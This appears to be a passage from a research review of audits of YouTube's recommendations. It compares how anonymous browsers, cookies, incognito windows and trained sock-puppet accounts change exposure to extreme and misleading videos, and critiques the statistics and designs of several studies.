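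The study also cannot show that YouTube had changed, because it has no measurements from before YouTube's January 2019 changes. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* nevertheless cites it as suggesting a decline in "rabbit hole" effects. The study's low figures for conspiracy channels are consistent with YouTube's statement that it was demoting borderline videos and promoting established news outlets.

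### A viewer with no past

The preprint drew immediate criticism. Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that its design rested on a flawed premise. McCann wrote the most careful reply, *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*. He thought the data valuable but objected to how far the two researchers had generalised from it. He rewrote their abstract to show what they could have claimed, limiting every finding to "users who are new to the platform" and have no viewing history.

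Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated the objection. They wrote that a logged-in user might see a different list, but that they did not expect a drastic difference, because it would be strange for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to logged-in and anonymous viewers. As McCann points out, the YouTube engineering paper they cite in support describes a system that uses watch history. The same criteria can still produce different results. A system that always picks the video a person is most likely to watch will pick differently for a viewer with no history and for someone who has just watched 50 conspiracy videos.

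Elsewhere in the paper, the two researchers concede much of this. They name anonymity as their main limitation and say they expect recommendations to become more finely tuned with each video a person watches. They also report that a personal account received suggestions very similar to its earlier viewing, along with some from more mainstream channels. This anecdote about one account is at least as consistent with viewing history affecting recommendations as with it having no effect.

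Anonymity also affects the traffic estimates. The formula uses views from everyone who watched a video, including regular viewers with long histories, but recommendations from an account with no history. The 5.5 million figure therefore estimates how many impressions there would have been if YouTube had ignored every viewer's history.

This could matter a great deal for conspiracy channels. They had about twice as many views as the White Identitarian channels, yet received almost no recommendations in the data. Their viewers must have found them in other ways, such as subscriptions, searches, links on other sites or personalised recommendations that the program could not record. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos should also appear strongest in anonymous data, because subscribers were exempt.

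The people at the centre of the debate also have viewing histories. Balan notes in *Building radical identities* that Ledwich himself cited Caleb Cain, whom the New York Times had profiled as a man radicalised by far-right videos and later drawn back by left-wing ones. Cain watched dozens of videos a day, so we can learn little about what YouTube recommended to him from an account with no viewing history.

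McCann's objection limits the study but does not show that the study's conclusion is wrong for people with viewing histories. Finding out required collecting recommendations made to such viewers.

### Adding watch histories

Laukemper had already begun this work as a student at the University of Groningen. In his master's thesis, *Classifying Political YouTube Channels With Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), he applies McCann's objection to a group of studies, including the one by Ledwich and Zaitsev. He writes that none of the experimenters had logged in, although more than two billion people log in to YouTube at least once a month. Ledwich helped him design an experiment to collect personalised recommendations, but in the thesis he leaves the analysis of the results for later.

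*Radical bubbles on YouTube?* compares bots with an anonymous viewer. Each bot has a persona, a set of preferences that its watch history is meant to express. The comparison shows how watch history affects recommendations, which the first study could not measure.

A team that repeats its own anonymous test with viewing histories can keep its categories of extreme content, and it knows how it applied them the first time. If one team's anonymous crawl were compared with another team's trained-bot audit, the difference between their figures would reflect their different definitions of extreme content as well as the effect of viewing history.

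An even greater advantage is that the second study has an anonymous viewer of its own. The change from the first study's anonymous viewer to a later persona has two parts:

later persona − first anonymous viewer = (later persona − later anonymous viewer) + (later anonymous viewer − first anonymous viewer)

Suppose, with invented figures, that mainstream channels made up 60 percent of the first anonymous viewer's recommendations, 50 percent of the second anonymous viewer's and 35 percent of a persona's. The persona's history would account for 15 points of the 25-point drop, and other changes between the studies would account for the remaining 10. Without the second anonymous viewer, a reader might attribute all 25 points to the history.

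Since the first study, YouTube had had time to alter its system, and the team had changed its list of channels and how it classified them. Three people cannot watch enough video to label thousands of channels, so members of the team had been looking for ways to automate the work. The classifier in Laukemper's thesis was trained on the labels from the first study. It could tell political channels from non-political ones with 96 percent accuracy, but was much worse at assigning political categories. On average, 63 percent of the channels it put in a category belonged there, and it found only 53 percent of the channels that belonged in a category.

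Errors of this size can hide an effect of viewing history. Suppose conspiracy channels make up 14 percent of a persona's recommendations and 8 percent of an anonymous viewer's. If a classifier detects only 53 percent of them in both cases and makes about the same number of false identifications for each viewer, the measured gap is about 3 points instead of the true 6.

Clark and Zaitsev (2020) tried another method, grouping channels by the public subscription lists of people who comment on them. This method can handle far more channels than earlier ones, but it could exaggerate how closed the groups are. YouTube's recommendations also draw on shared audiences, so many recommendations would stay inside such a group even for a viewer without a history.

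These changes matter much more to any claim that YouTube became better or worse between the two studies than to the comparison between a persona and the anonymous viewer in the same study. That persona and viewer both face the same system, channel list and classifier.

The second study can test whether the first one's finding about anonymous viewers extends to people with viewing histories, which Ledwich and Zaitsev had assumed with little evidence. It cannot overturn the finding for anonymous viewers themselves. If personas are shown fewer mainstream channels than the anonymous viewer, then YouTube favours those channels less once it has a viewing history. If a conspiracy persona is also shown more conspiracy videos, the claim that YouTube discourages extreme viewing fails for the people it most concerns. Only the 2022 paper's figures can show how large these differences are, and whether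 conspiracy personas were shown more or less of their own kind of content than other personas were. The first study collected only the suggestions beside videos, so it provides no evidence about the homepage.

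## The same searches and videos seen by identified and hidden viewers

Some audits measure the effect of history directly by comparing what YouTube recommends to a viewer it can identify with what it recommends to one it cannot. Spinelli and Crovella (2020), in *How YouTube Leads Privacy-Seeking Users Away from Reliable Information*, found that the hidden viewer received extreme recommendations more often than the identified one. If personalisation were the main source of these recommendations, the hidden viewer should have received fewer.

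### More privacy, more extreme suggestions

Spinelli and Crovella's study simulated a viewer who repeatedly chose the next video at random from the recommendations, according to Yesilada and Lewandowsky. The recommendations generally led away from reliable sources and, over time, toward channels with extreme and unscientific views. Viewers who kept their personal information hidden received "much more extreme and unreliable recommendations" than others. Spinelli and Crovella also tracked this difference over time and call the trade-off between privacy and reliability "generally pervasive". They do not quantify it in their abstract.

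In the two-by-two table's terms, the history effect was negative. Spinelli and Crovella's outcome includes unscientific channels as well as political extremism, which may partly explain why their study seems to contradict Ledwich and Zaitsev, who found that YouTube sent anonymous viewers toward mainstream news. Ledwich and Zaitsev also counted only the suggestions beside each video, while Spinelli and Crovella's simulated viewer kept clicking.

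Why would hiding make things worse? The explanations below are conjecture.

The simplest is dilution. An identified viewer's suggestions are partly about that person's own interests, and most people's interests are harmless. To put invented numbers on this, let 3 percent of the suggestions beside an ordinary video be extreme, and 50 percent of those beside an extreme one. A hidden viewer gets only these. An identified viewer who likes cookery and football gets half of their suggestions from that history, none of them extreme, so the two rates fall to 1.5 and 25 percent. If *a* is the rate beside ordinary videos and *b* the rate beside extreme ones, the share of extreme videos in a long random walk settles at

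a ÷ (1 + a − b)

This is 0.03 ÷ 0.53, or 5.7 percent, for the hidden viewer and 0.015 ÷ 0.765, or 2.0 percent, for the identified one. The gap is 1.5 points after one click but grows to 3.7 as the walk goes on, because the cookery and football also help the identified viewer get back out. The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for someone whose history is full of conspiracy videos. We therefore can't use a comparison with ordinary identified viewers to work out what personalisation does to people who already watch extreme material.

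Another possibility is that a system without a user's history relies more on co-viewing data, which are noisy for obscure videos. If people who browse privately watch more fringe material than average, the system could also come to associate unidentified viewers with such material.

Advertising offers a loose parallel. Mai, Coelho and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments in five countries on what happens when YouTube users turn off ad personalisation. As the title *More and Scammier Ads* indicates, these users saw more ads, and the ads were more often scams. But advertisers pay for their placements, so the mechanism may be quite different.

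A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, used 100 sock puppets that never logged in. Each watched a sports video, because YouTube's homepage otherwise stayed empty, then read news articles on other websites before returning to the homepage. Some puppets used Chrome with its default settings, which let Google track them across sites. Others used Brave, a browser that blocks such tracking. The videos recommended in Chrome became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The videos recommended in Brave showed no such increase.

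This preliminary result is better evidence that tracking changes the topic of recommendations than that it makes them less truthful. A video debunking a false claim uses much the same words as one promoting it. The puppets also started from sport, so any shift toward news would probably bring their recommendations closer to political claims, whether true or false.

### Two windows at the same moment

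When auditors send out a hidden viewer and an identified one separately, the difference between their results has several sources:

observed difference = effect of history + effect of date + effect of location + chance

Suppose a hidden viewer finds on Monday that 4 percent of YouTube's suggestions contain misinformation. On Tuesday YouTube deletes a large channel, and on Wednesday an identified viewer finds 2 percent. Both viewers might have seen 4 percent on Monday and 2 percent on Wednesday, so the deletion could explain a drop that seems to come from the identified viewer's history. If both look at the same moment from the same computer, differences in date and location can't affect the comparison.

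Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two unrelated observations has a standard deviation of about 14. If the scores in each pair have a correlation of 0.8, because the same news and place affect both, that standard deviation falls to about 6. An auditor then needs only a fifth as many observations for the same precision.

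*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, 2023) used this design before the 2022 US midterm elections to look for false claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Its 99 American participants (39 percent Democrats, 34 percent independents and 26 percent Republicans) installed a Chrome extension that opened two windows in the background every day for nine days, a standard one signed in to the participant's own YouTube account and an incognito one. The researchers treated the incognito window as unpersonalised, although YouTube may still be able to recognise something about the user.

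Both windows ran the same 88 searches, which the researchers chose from Google's data on popular and rare queries and from the keywords uploaders attached to videos alleging fraud. The extension also opened 45 seed videos: 15 that supported the fraud claims, 15 neutral ones and 15 that opposed them. It watched each seed for two minutes, clicked on the up-next video and repeated this until it had followed five recommendations. It played the supporting seeds on the first three days, the neutral ones on the next three and the opposing ones last. Between these stages, it deleted the history it had created.

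### Different trails, similar amounts of misinformation

Juneja and colleagues compared the windows using the Jaccard index, which is the number of videos that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. They defined personalisation as 1 minus this index. For example, two five-video trails that share two videos contain eight different videos in total, so their index is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, and their personalisation is 0.75.

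Search results were nearly the same in both windows. The up-next trails were very different, though somewhat less so when they started from opposing seeds. An analysis by interface, a think tank, found a similar contrast in data from DataSkop, a project coordinated by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Up-next suggestions were far more personalised than search results or YouTube's news playlist, and they differed between logged-in and logged-out use.

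Trails exaggerate the difference at each step, however. Once their up-next videos differ, the two windows differ in the video being played as well as in history. If the windows agreed 60 percent of the time when playing the same video, and never again after they split, only 8 percent of trails would match all the way (0.6 to the fifth power), and an average of 1.4 of the five videos would match. Chance may also add to the difference, but the design had no second incognito window to show how far two viewers without a history would diverge.

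Although the suggestions changed a great deal when YouTube could identify the viewer, the standard and incognito trails did not differ significantly in election misinformation (t = −0.62, p = 0.53). This result agrees with neither the idea that personalisation is the main danger nor Spinelli and Crovella's finding that hidden viewers fare worse.

Juneja and colleagues go too far when they say there was "no difference" in the amount of misinformation, because a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a small one. Their method of scoring each trail can also hide differences. They counted a supporting video as +1, an opposing one as −1 and anything else as 0, with more weight on earlier positions, so the score ran from −1 to +1. A trail with one supporting and one opposing video can therefore score close to zero, as a trail of unrelated videos would. Averaging across people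 can also cancel out opposite effects, for example if history brought Republicans more misinformation and Democrats less.

The results from the signed-in windows give some reason to suspect this. Republicans received more misinformation than Democrats after neutral seeds, and independents received more than Democrats after supporting seeds. But the researchers found no overall gap between the signed-in and incognito windows, so they dropped the incognito trails from the rest of their analysis. Those trails could have shown whether the party differences came from people's histories or from something else, such as where they lived.

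Labelling errors are another problem. A classifier labelled most of the roughly 47,000 videos and was wrong about 9 percent of the time in testing. Only 431 videos, under 1 percent, were labelled as supporting, so even a modest number of errors could obscure a real difference between the windows.

### What followed each kind of seed

For 84 of the 88 search queries, the results leaned toward videos that opposed the fraud claims, most strongly when the query mentioned fraud. The other four were mostly odd phrases such as "ballots in garbage".

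For the trails, Juneja and colleagues report an echo chamber: the average score was highest after supporting seeds, lower after neutral ones and lowest after opposing ones. Their step-by-step figures for the signed-in windows tell a more complicated story. Added up by destination, they give these shares of all recommended videos, in percent:

| Seed | Recommended video | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
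|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Supports fraud claims | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Supporting | Opposes them | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Neutral | Supports fraud claims | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Neutral | Opposes them | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Opposing | Supports fraud claims | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Opposing | Opposes them | 25.1 | 22.8 | 25.9 |

Opposing seeds led to many more opposing videos, so there was an echo chamber in that direction. But in all three groups, supporting seeds led to fewer supporting videos than neutral seeds did, and to more opposing videos than supporting ones. The paper reports a positive average score for these trails, which is hard to explain unless the score included the seed itself. Including it would add +1 at the top position of every trail from a supporting seed. This would not account for the result for the two windows, since both started from the same seeds.

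YouTube's interventions may explain why the neutral seeds did worse. Juneja and colleagues chose the most-viewed seeds available and acknowledge that YouTube might have adjusted the recommendations beside popular misinformation. A neutral clip of a presidential debate might not have triggered the authoritative sources that YouTube had planned to place beside borderline videos. The order could also have contributed, because all the supporting seeds were run on earlier days than the neutral ones. Pairing the windows controls for changes over time only when comparing viewers, not seeds.

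The homepages changed little after the trails. The direction of the change is unclear because the paper's formula subtracts the later score from the earlier one, but the sign is interpreted in the discussion as if the subtraction were reversed.

Election misinformation is also a different outcome from extremism. Most of the supporting videos in the trails came from Fox News and Fox Business, which few studies would class as extreme channels. A white-nationalist video that did not mention the election would have scored 0 as irrelevant. The study shows that a viewer's identity can greatly change the up-next trail without measurably changing the amount of one kind of falsehood, in a country where YouTube was trying to suppress that falsehood. Personalisation might still affect how much white-nationalist material people see.

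### Clean browsers and a BBC video

In July 2019, ten students tried a rough version of the missing control for chance differences between viewers, using a browser extension that records YouTube's suggestions. Tracking Exposed's *Quick tour on YouTube algorithm* describes how they opened the same video at the same time in newly installed copies of Brave, with no cookies and no log-in. Most of the 20 suggestions beside the video were the same for all of them. When they used their everyday browsers, logged in to their own accounts, most suggestions were unique to one student. Because the suggestions in the clean browsers were so similar, chance probably explains only a small part of the differences among the personal ones.

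Tracking Exposed also compared the suggestions beside a compilation of cute cats with those beside a clip of the British politician Philip Hammond on a no-deal Brexit. In the clean browsers, YouTube labelled 7 percent of the suggestions beside the cat video "Recommended for you" and none of those beside the Hammond clip. In the personal browsers, almost half of the suggestions beside the Hammond clip had that label. The group inferred that YouTube treats political videos differently, but one video of each kind is too few to establish that.

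A larger test followed at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Tracking Exposed invited volunteers to open five BBC videos about the virus on 25 or 26 March 2020, in Chinese, Spanish, English, Portuguese and Arabic, and to leave each open for about ten seconds. The organisers chose the BBC because they wanted an equally trustworthy source in every language. Volunteers could choose whether to log in, and the extension recorded whether they did.

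Sanna, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *YTTREX*, analysed the top 20 suggestions beside each video for the 68 participants. Of the recommended videos, 57 percent appeared only once in the experiment, and about 17 percent appeared more than five times. According to Tracking Exposed's *WEtest YOUtube*, the only video that every participant received was a BBC live stream in Arabic.

Most videos reached only a few participants, and the pattern was similar whether or not people had logged in. Sanna and colleagues do not report how many suggestions the logged-in and logged-out groups had in common. Suggestions varied more among the logged-out volunteers than in the students' clean browsers, where they were mostly the same. This may be because the volunteers used browsers set to different languages and took part at different times over two days, and some of those who had not logged in presumably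 still had cookies. Participants also chose whether to log in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A design with two windows per person avoids all of these problems.

Sanna and colleagues take the 57 percent as evidence of a filter bubble, in which an algorithm gives each person a separate selection of information. The figure may overstate how much people's screens differed, because it counts distinct videos and not places on the screen. If 68 people each saw 20 suggestions, with 12 the same for everyone and 8 unique to each person, there would be 556 distinct videos (12 + 68 × 8). About 98 percent of those videos would appear only once, yet any two people would share 60 percent of their suggestions.

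The test also cast doubt on whether YouTube's official programming interface reflects what users see on screen. Sanna and colleagues used it to retrieve 50 related videos for each of the same five BBC clips. Only 11 percent of the suggestions that logged-in participants received were among them. O'Callaghan and colleagues had relied on that interface to crawl extreme-right channels, so what they collected may have differed from what a regular viewer saw. However, YouTube's system had changed a good deal in the seven years between the two studies.

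Sanna and colleagues did not analyse what the recommended videos contained, so the suggestions that only one person received could have been conspiracy theories about the virus or unrelated videos such as football highlights.

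## What logging out removes and what it leaves in place

A logged-out viewer may still have a history, because YouTube can recognise a browser by its cookies, the small files that websites store in it. Google says one of these cookies "may enable personalized recommendations on YouTube based on past views and searches". It expires six months after its last use. YouTube's *View, delete, or turn on or off watch history* includes instructions for signed-out viewers.

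*Tubes & Bubbles* (2020), a study of the links between YouTube videos, says that personalised suggestions depend on either a login or a cookie. An auditor who logs out but keeps the cookies can still receive personalised suggestions.

### A test of the auditors' own methods

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, measured how much auditors' choices of method affect their results. They suspected that audits of YouTube contradict one another partly because auditors set up their sock puppets differently. YouTube makes automated sign-ups difficult and may ask for a phone number, so many auditors save money by giving each puppet a browser with its own cookies instead of an account. Chandio and colleagues bought accounts from Google at $8 a month each and compared the two approaches.

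Every puppet first watched 32 training videos, ten more than an earlier audit had found necessary for personalisation. The niche training videos came from fringe Reddit forums on subjects such as the flat earth and averaged 25,000 views. The mainstream training videos covered the same subjects, but were the most popular results of searches such as "flat earth debunked" and averaged 5.9 million views. Each puppet then opened a seed video on an unrelated subject. The niche seed had 7,100 views and the mainstream seed over 3.8 million.

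From the seed, the puppets explored a recommendation tree, made up of the suggestions beside the seed, the suggestions beside those videos, and so on for ten steps. YouTube offered at least 40 suggestions beside each video, so a complete tree would have about 10 quadrillion paths (40 to the tenth power). Chandio and colleagues followed five of them. One always took the top suggestion, one always took the last, and three took positions in between, chosen in advance. Each path had its own puppet, because a reused puppet would have carried its history from one path into the next. The five paths together produced a tree of roughly 2,000 suggestions.

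The researchers synchronised the crawls so that puppets under two settings reached the same position in their trees within seconds of each other. All the puppets connected from one location. At each position, the researchers recorded the suggested videos' average view count, the diversity of their channels, and the topics of their titles and descriptions.

Two trees will differ even if their settings are identical, because YouTube's recommendations are partly random. The researchers therefore measured two kinds of difference and subtracted one from the other:

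effect = average difference between trees with different settings − average difference between trees with the same settings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account's tree and a cookie browser's tree typically differ by 4 million views, while two accounts' trees differ by 3 million. The effect of having an account is the gap between those figures, 1 million views. If the two accounts' trees also differed by 4 million, the effect would be zero.

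### Accounts, cookies and cleared histories

Chandio and colleagues found no detectable difference in the popularity, channel diversity or subject matter of recommendations between logged-in accounts and logged-out browsers that kept their cookies. The difference in popularity was 0.05 million views, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.90 to 0.99 million.

Clearing the watch history changed both the popularity and the subject matter of the recommendations. Two groups of logged-in accounts watched the mainstream training videos, and one group then deleted its history before opening the seed. The cleared accounts received more popular suggestions, averaging 12.34 million views against 8.47 million. The effect on popularity was 2.65 million views (interval 1.82 to 3.46). Without a history, YouTube probably recommends what is popular in general. If so, the viewer's anonymity may partly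 explain the preference for mainstream channels that Ledwich and Zaitsev found in recommendations to an anonymous viewer.

The clearing test shows that YouTube used an account's training, so the match between accounts and cookie browsers can't be explained by YouTube ignoring the training in both. Since the cookie browsers got similar recommendations, they probably kept their history as well. "Logged out" and "non-personalised" are therefore different conditions, and a browser that has watched 32 videos without logging in belongs in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, with the viewers who have a history.

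This inference would be firmer if Chandio and colleagues had also deleted the cookies from some trained browsers and looked for the same change. The login test was also small, with four trees in each condition. These give 16 comparisons between conditions and 12 within them, but each tree appears in several comparisons, so together they contain much less information than 28 independent ones. The average was 9.20 million views for the accounts and 7.72 million for the cookie browsers, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

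The login test found no difference, but this does not prove that logging in has no effect. Replacing all 32 training videos with the niche set, while keeping the same seed, had an effect of 0.84 million views. The interval for the login test includes an effect of that size, so logging in could matter as much as a complete change of training videos, and this test might have missed it.

The login test also used only mainstream training and a mainstream seed. YouTube might treat accounts and cookies alike for someone who watches popular debunking videos but differently for someone who watches white-nationalist ones, especially because it exempts subscribers from its demotion of borderline videos. None of the three measures captures how extreme a video is. Alex Jones's channel was popular, so recommendations with more views are not necessarily less extreme.

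Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, report evidence against the match. In their trials, logged-out browsers and logged-in accounts differed in how closely the recommendations resembled the videos watched. They give no figures, so their result is hard to compare with Chandio and colleagues' interval. They also preferred accounts because a cookie history belongs to one browser session, and an interruption during a run lasting several days can erase it. The puppet would then continue the audit without a history, perhaps without the auditor noticing.

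The two teams largely agree on the effect of clearing an account's history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused more than 150 accounts and found no trace of earlier topics in the first recommendations after a reset. But Chandio and colleagues caution that they did not compare a cleared account with a new one, about which Google would hold no earlier data. Their test shows that clearing removes some of a history's effect, but perhaps not all.

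### The latest video against the earlier ones

Chandio and colleagues also compared the effects of the seed and the training set. Changing the seed had a popularity effect of 1.51 million views after mainstream training and 2.87 million after niche training. Changing the training set had an effect of 0.84 million with the mainstream seed and 1.82 million with the niche one. They concluded that YouTube has a strong "recency bias", so one recent video can overwhelm many earlier ones.

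The group averages in the same paper make this ranking less certain. For each combination of training and seed, the researchers collected eight trees and split them in half. They used one half to test the effect of training and the other to test the effect of the seed. The average views, in millions, were:

| Training | Seed | Half used to test training | Half used to test the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
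| Mainstream | Mainstream | 7.15 | 10.71 |
| Mainstream | Niche | 4.32 | 7.78 |
| Niche | Mainstream | 4.94 | 4.93 |
| Niche | Niche | 1.80 | 1.72 |

In the half used to test training, changing the seed moves the average by about 3 million views (2.83 or 3.14) and changing the training moves it by a little less (2.21 or 2.52), which agrees with the paper's ranking. In the other half, the seed's effect is again about 3 million, but the training's is about 6 million (5.78 or 6.06), so the ranking reverses. In the top row, identical settings produced averages 3.56 million apart, a bigger gap than any effect in the first half. Changes on YouTube could explain part of that gap if some of these trees ran on different days. Either way, four trees are too few to settle whether the seed or the training has more influence on popularity.

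The evidence somewhat favours the seed over training as the stronger influence on the subjects of the suggestions. Changing the seed altered the subjects after both kinds of training, while changing the training had a detectable effect only beside the niche seed. Two sets of suggestions on the same path were also less similar when more clicks separated them. The suggestions averaged 13.73 million views at the first step and 5.97 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. Recording only the suggestions beside the first video may therefore make YouTube look more mainstream than it would if the audit kept clicking.

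"Recency bias" could describe two different mechanisms. YouTube might give the most recent video in a person's history the most weight, which would be personalisation. Or it might base most of its up-next suggestions on the video on screen, which would make those suggestions the same for everyone. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the video on screen is also the latest entry in the history. The seed's effect over a whole tree also includes the effects of later videos, since a different seed leads to different videos at each of the next ten steps.

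### Removing signs of interest

A cleaner test keeps the video on screen the same and changes only the history. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, did this with 139 logged-in puppets in August 2022. Each puppet watched 40 videos on the Alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic by one method, such as pressing "Not interested" on a recommendation or deleting videos from its watch history. A control group only refreshed the homepage. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside one fixed video on the topic before the puppets watched the videos, after they watched them and after the attempted removal.

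The share of suggestions on the puppet's topic, in percent, changed as follows during the viewing:

| Topic | Homepage before | Homepage after | Up next before | Up next after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 2 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Antitheism | 11 | 37 | 26 | 37 |
| Political left | 6 | 28 | 41 | 42 |
| Political right | 9 | 29 | 12 | 28 |

Only the Alt-right row concerns extreme content, meaning channels that promote white nationalism. After a puppet had watched 40 videos from such channels, the history effect was 18 percentage points on the homepage and −1 point beside an Alt-right video. Personalisation mostly returned these puppets to channels they had already watched. Those channels supplied about three quarters of the Alt-right suggestions on the homepage, and no new Alt-right channels appeared beside the video. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube was suppressing other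 Alt-right channels or whether few remained on the site.

A user's history significantly changed the up-next list for antitheism and the political right, so the video on screen does not always mask the effect of that history.

Removing the signs of interest changed the homepage much more than the up-next list. Pressing "Not interested" cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88 percent on average, and deleting watched videos cut it by 77 percent. In the up-next list beside the fixed video, the topic's share fell by 9 and 20 percent, and no method produced a statistically significant change. Liu and colleagues suggest that the video being played may affect the up-next list more than anything the user did earlier. They point out that bots in an audit by Tomlein and colleagues saw fewer conspiracy videos in the up-next list after watching debunking videos, but those bots had also switched the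 video on screen from one promoting a conspiracy theory to one debunking it.

The lack of significant changes is weaker evidence than the averages. Each method had five puppets per topic, so the statistical test could detect a fall only if nearly all five moved the same way. Watching neutral news cut the antitheist share of the up-next list from 28 to 6 percent, and even that fall was not significant. But the homepage tests were just as small, and several falls there were significant, so the homepage and the up-next list probably do respond differently.

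This agrees with YouTube's own account of the homepage and the up-next list. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that the up-next list stopped reflecting a former far-right preference within about 30 moderate videos, while the homepage continued to reflect it for longer. Losing a history by logging out should therefore change the homepage more than the up-next list.

### Reading the news on other sites

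Google can also collect information from a logged-out browser on sites other than YouTube. Google says that when someone visits a site that uses its advertising or analytics tools or embeds a YouTube video, the browser automatically sends Google the page's address and the visitor's IP address, and that Google may set cookies. In a separate notice, Google tells signed-out users that it processes such data partly to customise content.

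Chouaki and colleagues compared Chrome and Brave to test whether this affects recommendations. They used 100 logged-out sock puppets in six groups. Four groups read news sites of different political leanings, from extreme left to extreme right, one read articles that fact-checkers had tagged as misinformation, and a control group read nothing. On each of five consecutive days, every puppet outside the control group visited 20 articles, accepted the cookie banners, scrolled for up to a minute and returned to YouTube's homepage.

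The comparison covered 23,854 suggestions made before the puppets read the articles and 27,162 made afterwards. The suggestions shifted slightly toward known false claims, by 0.0134, but only where the browser allowed tracking. The puppets had watched only a sports video on YouTube, so an audit that controlled only their YouTube viewing would have missed any influence from the articles.

The paper gives no margin of error for this preliminary figure and does not report the six groups separately. If the groups were equal in size in both browsers, each contained only about eight puppets. Without the control group's figures, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the articles and how much from ordinary shifts on YouTube over the five days. The Brave puppets help here because they ran over the same period, but Brave differs from Chrome in more ways than blocking trackers. The planned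 comparison with logged-in puppets should show whether an account adds anything to what the trackers already supply.

### Browsers with no history at all

An auditor can also remove the browser's history by starting each session with a new browser and destroying it afterwards. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, did this over 12,000 times during the French presidential campaign of 2022. Each bot opened YouTube's national news section without cookies, watched a randomly chosen video for about five minutes, and let autoplay select four more. The researchers collected 1.31 million suggestions and identified the party of each politician among the 1,000 most recommended sources. The study classes politicians as extreme if they belong to a far-left or far-right party, as Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Florian Philippot do. This is a much milder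 category than the white nationalism in the audit by Liu and colleagues.

Far-left and far-right politicians dominated the political suggestions from the first step, when the browser had almost no history. The size of their lead is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of totals. One lists 444,116 suggestions for the far left, which cannot be right, since all YouTube-native creators together received at most about 325,000. The counts in the paper's statistical models, which do fit the overall total, are about 88,000 for the far left, 15,000 for the far right, and roughly 1,000 for the left, centre and right combined. By these counts, far-left and far-right politicians made up about 8 percent of all suggestions and outnumbered the moderates by around a hundred to one.

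The pattern is present at the first step, so personalisation cannot explain it. But it may simply reflect which politicians make popular videos. The 1,000 sources included only five moderate-left channels and two centrist ones, and Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether YouTube amplified the imbalance or reproduced it.

A fresh browser also starts to build a viewing history once it plays a video. Later in each session, a video by a far-left or far-right politician made further suggestions from the same camp much more likely. By then the bot had a short viewing history as well as a political video on screen, so the study cannot separate their effects.

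Auditors can now rarely test YouTube's homepage without a watch history. In December 2020, Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) could still do so in *It is just a flu*, using a browser with no account or history. They found that 1.9 percent of the homepage videos were pseudoscience, such as flat-earth or anti-vaccine material, compared with 9.8 percent for an account that had watched such videos. Android Authority's *Your YouTube homepage could soon go blank* (2023) reported in August 2023 that YouTube was ending homepage recommendations for signed-in users who had switched off their watch history. New logged-out browsers now get no homepage recommendations either, so Chouaki and colleagues had to start with a sports video. Any auditor has to choose a first video, and the choice may affect the baseline.

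The table below lists what YouTube can use in each condition. In every condition, it can also use the video on screen, the device type, the language and the approximate location. Chrome deletes an incognito window's cookies when the user closes it, so the window can build up a history while it is open. The election audit by Juneja and colleagues played several videos in a row in its incognito windows, so its "unpersonalised" trails may have reflected a few minutes of viewing.

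| Condition | What YouTube may still know about the viewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh browser, logged out | Nothing about earlier viewing; a new history starts with the first video | Figeac and colleagues |
| Logged out with cookies kept | Earlier views and searches in that browser; visits to other sites that use Google's services, unless the browser blocks tracking | Chandio and colleagues; Chouaki and colleagues |
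| Incognito window | Views and searches since the window opened; the same IP address as the user's ordinary window | Juneja and colleagues |
| New account | Details given at sign-up, such as age and gender; no viewing until training begins | Chandio and colleagues, before training |
| Account with cleared history | Sign-up details; subscriptions and likes unless the user removes them too; any older data Google still holds | Chandio and colleagues; Hosseinmardi and colleagues |
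| Account with full history | Views, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and survey answers | Juneja and colleagues, signed-in windows |

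## Automated accounts given extreme viewing histories

Logging out or clearing an account shows what YouTube recommends when it has less data about a viewer. Researchers can also give an account an extreme viewing history and measure how its recommendations change. Whittaker, Looney and colleagues did this on YouTube and Reddit in *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021), which they describe as the first experiment on extremist content to take personalisation into account.

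### Two weeks on YouTube and Reddit

The researchers opened three YouTube accounts and subscribed each one to the same 20 channels, ten of them far-right and ten on apolitical subjects such as sport or weather. For the first week, the accounts only visited the homepage, twice a day. In the second week, one account watched ten videos from its homepage at each visit, seven from far-right channels and three from apolitical ones. The second account watched three from far-right channels and seven from apolitical ones, and the third watched only a starter video. YouTube showed the three accounts 1,443 videos in January and February 2019, when it had just promised to recommend fewer borderline videos.

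Two researchers scored the videos on the Extremist Media Index, which has three levels. Extreme items glorify or justify violence, or dehumanise a group of people. Fringe items are radical but do not justify violence, and everything else is moderate. Many of the videos ran for hours, so the researchers judged them on the first five minutes. In a trial they agreed on 74 percent of the YouTube items. Under this strict definition, only 6 percent of the videos were extreme, and another 28 percent were fringe.

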